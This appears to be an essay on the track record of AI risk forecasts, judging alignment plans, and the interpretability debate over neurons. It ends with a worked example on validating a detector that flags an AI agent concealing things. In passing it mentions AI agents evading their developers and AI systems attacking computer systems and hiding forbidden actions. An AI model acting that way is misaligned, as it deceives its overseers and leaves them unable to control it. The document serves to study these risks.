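Some critics cite a different record, that of warnings about AI itself. At the 2024 conference where Sarah Guo compared fears of AI to fears of trains, the journalist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, writes that safety fears have taken over public discussion of AI at least once a year since 2023, in familiar terms.

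A warning has failed only if it made a claim that turned out to be false. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI models set no date for a disaster, and neither did the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction later that year. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said in 2023 that AI would surpass people within 5 to 20 years, so his prediction remains open until 2043. Sinha cites a more urgent warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and said that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". That prediction is also still open, and it will be hard to score even if everyone is alive in 2030, because Coxon said only that AI "could" do this.

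Late in 2024, a writer worried about AI catastrophe asked people on Twitter for a specific prediction of one that had already proved false. None of the replies gave a clear example. Several people mentioned GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI at first held back as too dangerous, but the company was worried about misinformation and other misuse. Another reply cited The Future Society, a non-profit organisation that in 2023 proposed strict rules for models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations. That threshold looks much too low, since developers had already released larger models without disaster, but proposing a precaution does not amount to predicting a disaster without it. The best candidate was an allegation, which the writer could not confirm, that the protest group StopAI had once warned of sudden extinction from any model above that size.

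This search was informal and probably missed things. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and most of the writer's followers were on the same side of the debate. A fair record would have to start from everything a chosen set of organisations had published. But the critics the writer checked had not cited any failed predictions either, even though they had every reason to.

Some warnings can't fail because they have no date. Yudkowsky, who thinks that AI could improve itself and disempower humanity with little notice, has repeatedly refused to say when. He may not know, in which case refusing is better than inventing a date. But a forecaster who never risks being wrong can't build a good record, so people have to judge his argument entirely on its content. The writer who made the search did accept a deadline, agreeing that critics may fairly say the safety movement cried wolf if AI capable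 of taking over has not appeared within about ten years.

### Dates for human-level AI

Forecasts of when AI will match people have a longer record, and many of their dates have passed. In 1950 Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 computers would pass his test of humanlike conversation about 30 percent of the time. Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Forecasters most often put it 15 to 25 years away, whatever year they were writing in.

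Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predicted dates looked no different from non-experts', and people still repeat this. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had misread a column of their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, but they took it to record whether the predictor was an expert. As a result, Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed it was a mistake.

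Armstrong then compared groups by their actual fields, in an analysis included in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* Among people working specifically on AGI, 54 percent of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent among other AI researchers and 47 percent among futurists. Among everyone else the share was 13 percent, and half of their predictions were for more than 75 years ahead. So people did tend to expect AI in about 20 years, but the evidence that experts know no more than laymen no longer holds.

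The record also leaves out many of the more cautious forecasts. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) says that optimists are more likely to enter the field, which might make the typical forecast from people in it about two decades too early. People are also more likely to publish a forecast if the date is soon, which might make published dates a few years earlier still. A survey from the 1970s covered about ten times as many people as the well-known public predictions of that period, and most of the computer scientists in it apparently did not expect human-level AI by 2014. They were right, but Armstrong and Sotala's database seems to count the whole survey as one prediction.

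As with the curriculum team's book, missed dates are weak evidence about whether AI will ever arrive, but they do count against people who consider a date inevitable. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from trends such as the growth of coal mining and predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) treat Adams as a forerunner of those who believe AI must transform society. They distinguish this belief from a weaker view they find in Bostrom's work, that a transformation is likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. They place most of the burden of proof on the claim of inevitability.

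### What forecasters thought AI could not do

People who expected too little of AI also have a track record. Forecasts that gave probabilities in advance are better evidence of it than anecdotes about sceptics who said a machine would never do something shortly before one did. From 2021 to 2023 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of how AI would score on several standard tests, including MATH, a set of competition problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, underestimated the scores, which were near the top of the range they had thought possible. By the second year the AI researchers had corrected much of their error, but the superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

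The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a larger contest, compared the two kinds of forecaster on both progress and catastrophe. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, some superforecasters and the rest experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes its stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts with others of their own type. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined groups debated the questions again before everyone submitted final forecasts. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament. They could win prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For some questions, including those too distant to score, the organisers rewarded them for correctly predicting other participants'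 answers.

The first two rows of the table give median forecasts of the risk from AI, which Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute summarised. The other rows, from the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, give the probabilities each group had assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10 percent of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
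| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four tests, the superforecasters by more than the experts. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But all four depended on how quickly language models were improving, so they are closer to a single observation. The experts gave the results an average probability of 24.6 percent and the superforecasters 9.7 percent, so treating them as one observation gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.5.

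Both groups underestimated AI but expected too much of cheap green hydrogen and of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across the 38 questions that had closed by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The first rule, which is the one on Alexander's rock, did well partly because many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen.

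### Why better forecasts of progress do not settle the risk

The experts were right about progress, but the tournament's data don't support concluding that they are therefore probably right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the closed questions with their estimates of long-term risk, and found correlations close to zero.

The forecasts help explain this. After the tournament, many participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the AI experts' from 2 percent to 6 percent. If rapid progress convinced everyone that AGI would arrive by then, the experts' figure would still be six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. Most of the disagreement is over what AGI would do, and scores on mathematics tests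 do little to resolve that.

Part of the disagreement may be about how long a disaster would take. When the date moved from 2100 to 2200, the superforecasters' estimate tripled to 3 percent, while the experts' rose only to 7 percent. The two groups are much closer on whether AGI will eventually destroy humanity than on whether it will do so this century.

Months of argument hardly changed the participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think they looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially on distant questions, where they ran little risk of an embarrassing score. Those most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. This partly supports AgentMa's view that the disagreement does not come from the facts. But the pattern could also arise among reasonable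 people who agree about the next few years and disagree about a danger that would appear later.

The experts were also not a random sample of their fields. About 42 percent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about AI, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 51 percent of experts had dropped out, compared with 19 percent of superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Another pointed to a survey of the public in which estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds instead of percentages. The experts and superforecasters were probably less easily swayed by the wording, since they were used to thinking about probabilities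 or about these risks, but a probability of 0.38 percent for an unprecedented event is still much less precise than it looks.

### Four claims with different records

Someone who says "AI is different" may mean that AI will progress rapidly, transform the economy, escape human control or cause extinction. Each of these claims has its own reference class, but people argue about them as if they were one claim.

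Many forecasts about rapid AI progress have now resolved, and in the ones above both experts and superforecasters expected too little. Anyone who predicts that AI will soon stall should explain why this forecast will be more accurate than those were. Davidson's low prior for AGI doesn't support such a prediction, because it leaves out recent progress. But forecasters have for the past 70 years also named dates that were too early, so the record doesn't justify accepting every predicted date.

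Electricity and computers are the best comparison for AI's effect on the economy, and they suggest that the change will be gradual. Better test scores do little to weaken that conclusion. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, but this revealed little about whether it could practise law, because exams reward knowledge that lawyers could already look up. Expecting astonishing AI models is consistent with expecting the economy to take decades to absorb them.

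The record on control is harder to interpret. Freitas-Groff's reference classes imply that AI would come to control between 5 and 60 percent of the resources now available to people. The range is wide because the classes include governments and corporations as well as dominant species. Losing control of resources isn't always a disaster, since people hand much of their income to governments and mostly get something back. Incidents in which AI agents evade their developers are closer comparisons. One occurred in 2026, though people discovered and investigated it. How much it raises the chance of a permanent loss of control depends on whether more capable agents would also be better at avoiding discovery.

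A track record is almost useless for judging the risk of extinction. Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the choice of reference classes and how one combines them. One class consists of past inventions that seemed threatening. None of them destroyed humanity, but we would not be here to observe it if one had. Freitas-Groff still concludes that the range is high enough to distinguish the danger from Pascal's mugging, though most of the classes don't support a probability of doom above 50%.

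The tournament's superforecasters and experts disagreed about the size of the risk, but both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent human extinction.

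## Judging alignment proposals that resemble failed ones

Much of the effort to prevent an AI catastrophe goes into alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, even when the systems are too capable for people to check their work. Researchers often reject a new proposal because it reminds them of old ones. They commonly object that it moves the hard part of the problem elsewhere instead of solving it. For example, if someone suggests using a second AI system to monitor the first, a critic will ask how the second will be monitored.

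### Plans that move the hard part

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Nate Soares argues that most of the plans he reviewed miss the hard part of the problem. He thinks the hard part is the "sharp left turn", when an AI system's abilities start to work in a wide range of new situations but its good behaviour does not carry over. He compares this to humans, who evolved to have children and then invented birth control.

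One plan was to train AI systems to be truthful and then ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares replied that nobody knew how to make truthfulness, or any other goal, survive the turn. Another plan was to train a second system to report what the first one knew. He thought the reporter would either lose track of the first system's concepts after the turn or have to become so capable that it posed the same problem.

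Soares did not object to a plan merely because he expected it to fail. He doubted John Wentworth's idea that concepts have a common format that people could use to understand even an alien mind, but he welcomed the research because success would solve a large part of the alignment problem. He also warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of the plans, and he had not shown most of his summaries to the people whose plans they described.

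Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center was working on the reporter, answered that Soares's obstacle was too vague to test a plan against. His team listed specific ways an AI system might come to do well in new situations, such as longer chains of reasoning or learning by trial and error after release, and asked whether the reporter would keep up. They found real problems, but none that seemed fatal. Christiano added that existing plans fail for more basic reasons, so their failures are not evidence of a sharp left turn. Another researcher objected that describing the obstacle precisely might be the hard part, and that a team that works only on well-described problems might never reach it.

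If Soares is right, the plans he criticised fail for the same reason, and a new plan belongs with them only if it also fails to explain how good behaviour would survive. But a critic who can't describe what a surviving goal would look like can make the same complaint about every plan, including one that works. A plan can also make progress by moving the hard part of the problem. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that Fermat's Last Theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves. The conjecture was still very hard to prove, but Wiles later proved enough of it to establish the theorem. It is better to ask where a new plan has moved the difficulty, and whether it is easier to deal with there.

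Soares and Christiano now both describe the danger as urgent. Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) cites the "continued difficulty of alignment" as one reason to fear an irreversible loss of control very soon. Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and that the hope is for AI systems to find a solution themselves. Soares's complaint applies to this hope too, since people would have to trust those systems or be able to check their solution.

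Evan Hubinger, another researcher whose plan Soares criticised, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models are "pretty well aligned", but that he is still very worried about future ones. Soares had said in 2022 that he did not expect present-day systems to give much more warning. If that is correct, current models are about equally likely to behave well whether he is right or wrong about alignment, so their good behaviour does little to settle the dispute. By the same reasoning, he can't treat their bad behaviour as strong support for his view.

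### How researchers gave up on neurons

Soares made an exception for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, although he doubted its tools would still work after a sharp left turn. Interpretability researchers have since returned to an idea that most of them had abandoned.

A neural network is made of neurons, simple units that each turn their inputs into a single number. The most obvious way to study a network is to find out what makes each neuron "fire", or produce a large number. One neuron in an image model fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If that theory is right, people can't learn much by studying neurons one at a time.

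Early measurements seemed to confirm this. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". A rater for the paper scored neurons in a small language model from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron. An OpenAI project in the same year found that about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

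Many researchers turned instead to *sparse autoencoders*, networks that describe another network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. They hoped that each feature would stand for one concept. But in 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that these features did worse than a simpler method at spotting harmful requests. By December, as the team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks and towards problems on which it could measure progress. Other researchers found that the usual scores for sparse autoencoders often can't distinguish features of a trained network from those of a network with random weights. When they can't, a good score is very weak evidence that the method has found anything.

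### Neurons reconsidered

The older approach began to recover in January 2026, when *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that tracing a model's computations through its neurons takes about as few parts as tracing them with sparse autoencoders.

In October, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its original evidence, some of which he had helped produce, including the OpenAI figure of 1.7 percent. He now estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons in one open language model have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative outputs are counted separately. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He calls his view a working hypothesis and warns that the numbers depend on what counts as one job.

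Cammarata's best evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image model that researchers had studied closely in the early years. They had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with later design improvements that help deep layers learn, and 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made the layer hard to interpret, it should have stayed that way. He also found that some neurons that seem to mix several ideas developed from a single one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself".

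Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, changed the test by looking at what a neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron they studied is active for questions about two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

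They also examined two other reasons for giving up on neurons. The meaning of a neuron's output stayed roughly the same across most layers, though researchers had thought it changed from layer to layer. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, tested three ways in which neurons could have turned out to be unreadable. When they silenced the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. Given a short description of a neuron, an AI judge could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, but the descriptions also let AI agents write passages that made neurons fire more strongly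 than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons mix unrelated concepts.

The argument is still unresolved. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that the 2.9 percent figure comes from a single model, and reports a similar test on 23 other models and variants. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons per word. The largest model in one family needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. So even if people can read every neuron, an explanation of one prediction may be too long to follow. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position, expecting something like superposition in the channel that carries information between layers but not in the neurons themselves.

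### Bad ideas and bad tools

Suppose that in 2022 a researcher thought it 50 percent likely that most neurons were readable, and that the tools of the time were certain to fail on unreadable neurons. If the tools also had an 80 percent chance of failing on readable ones, their failure should have lowered her confidence only to 44 percent. If that chance was only 10 percent, their failure should have lowered her confidence to 9 percent. She therefore needed to know how good the tools were to judge how much their failure should count.

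Cammarata and Shone and Dunlap have better grounds than most for blaming past failures on the tools, because they can show what the old methods missed. Other people can check this by looking at what the "John" neuron does or retraining the image model. A supporter who only promises that future tools will do better has given no reason to discount the old failures. The new tools also make further failures more informative. If researchers still can't explain important behaviour by reading neurons in five years, that will count against the idea much more than the 2023 scores did.

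Sparse autoencoders should be judged the same way. Their poor results in 2025 showed that another method was better at certain tasks, not that their features were meaningless.

### Believing, studying and relying

Believing that a proposal works, spending research time on it, and relying on it in a deployed system are separate decisions. Belief should follow the evidence, including the track record, but it can be reasonable to spend research time on an idea that will probably fail. Soares doubted Wentworth's plan, but wrote that if two hundred people were pursuing about a hundred largely unrelated plans like it, he would start to think the odds might be favourable. If a hundred independent plans each have a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent. An even chance of an obstacle that would defeat all of them would lower that to 32 percent. A field therefore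 has good reason to support some unlikely ideas, especially ones that would not all fail for the same reason.

Researchers may also move away from an idea even as it becomes more plausible. Ten days after Shone and Dunlap's results appeared, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described how Anthropic's team had shifted away from trying to break networks down completely. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to investigate why. Another is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more. Both reasons concern urgency, and neither implies that breaking networks down completely is impossible.

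Relying on a method requires evidence that it does a particular job better than the alternatives. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than programs trained on labelled examples. A company with such examples should normally use the trained program, however readable the neurons are.

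Most of the methods tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. In either case the model stops answering dangerous questions, so a company that checked only for that might not discover the difference until somebody found a way to recover the answers.

### A worked example

Suppose a team proposes a detector that reads an AI agent's internal activity and raises an alarm when the agent is concealing something. A critic replies that people have built such detectors before, and that they stopped working on newer models. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

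The reference class should be detectors that read a model's internal activity and have been tried on a newer model. A detector succeeds if it still catches nine out of ten concealments with few false alarms. "Alignment proposals" would be too broad because it includes training methods and treaties, which fail for different reasons.

The critic lists 3 successes and 27 failures. Three of the failures should be removed because nobody tried those detectors on a newer model, which leaves the odds of success at 1:8. A search through every paper from one conference shows that critics were twice as likely to mention a failure as a success, which doubles the odds to 1:4. But interviews suggest that for every published failure there was another that nobody wrote up, which halves the odds back to 1:8. The two biases happened to cancel, but nobody could have known that without checking.

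In 18 of the 24 remaining failures, the detector had learned to recognise the staged lies that its designers used as examples. The new team uses no examples and instead chooses neurons by what they contribute to the output. At odds of 1:8, out of every nine detectors one works, six fail because of the staged lies and two fail for other reasons. Only one of the three that avoided learning the staged lies worked, so the new detector's chance is one in three if it avoids that mistake too. Counting all 18 failures as successes would give 78 percent, which is too high because a detector that avoids one mistake can still make another. A reader who gives the new detector a 50 percent chance of avoiding the mistake, and otherwise uses the base rate of one in nine, should put its overall chance of working at 22 percent.

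The next step is a test that the old failures would not have passed. An outside team that doubts the new detector trains a newer model to conceal things in ways the detector's designers have never seen. It also runs the old detectors on this model. All three successful detectors pass, and none of the eight failed ones that still run do. Laplace's rule gives pass rates of 80 and 10 percent, a likelihood ratio of 8. The new detector passes, and its designers' confidence in their own reasoning did not affect the result.

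| Evidence taken into account | Odds that the detector works | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The critic's list | 1:9 | 10% |
| Untested detectors removed | 1:8 | 11% |
| Forgotten successes added | 1:4 | 20% |
| Unpublished failures added | 1:8 | 11% |
| An even chance that the main cause has gone | 2:7 | 22% |
| The test passed | 16:7 | 70% |

The last figure is probably too high. Six of the eight failed detectors in the test had learned to recognise staged lies, but if the new one is faulty, it may well have some other fault. The other two are too few to show how often detectors with other faults pass. If a quarter of those pass, the likelihood ratio is only 3.2 and the probability is 48 percent. About 60 percent is a reasonable compromise.

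At 60 percent, people should believe the detector is more likely than not to work, which they should not have believed before the test. Running the test was much easier to justify. If it cost £100,000 and a working detector would be worth £2 million, it was worth running at any probability above 5 percent, and even the probability from the critic's uncorrected list was 10 percent. The company might still have had a better use for the money, but the poor record alone was no reason to refuse the test.

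Suppose the company now wants to replace its human reviewers with the detector. This would save £1 million, but if the detector doesn't work, the company can expect to lose £50 million through concealments that nobody catches. It should replace the reviewers only if it is more than 98 percent sure that the detector works. A second, fully independent test with a likelihood ratio of 8 would raise the probability only from 60 to 92 percent. The company would also need to repeat the tests for each new model, since the earlier detectors failed on models that their designers had not studied. In the meantime, it can run the detector alongside the reviewers and count what each misses, as long as the reviewers don't become less careful because the detector is there.
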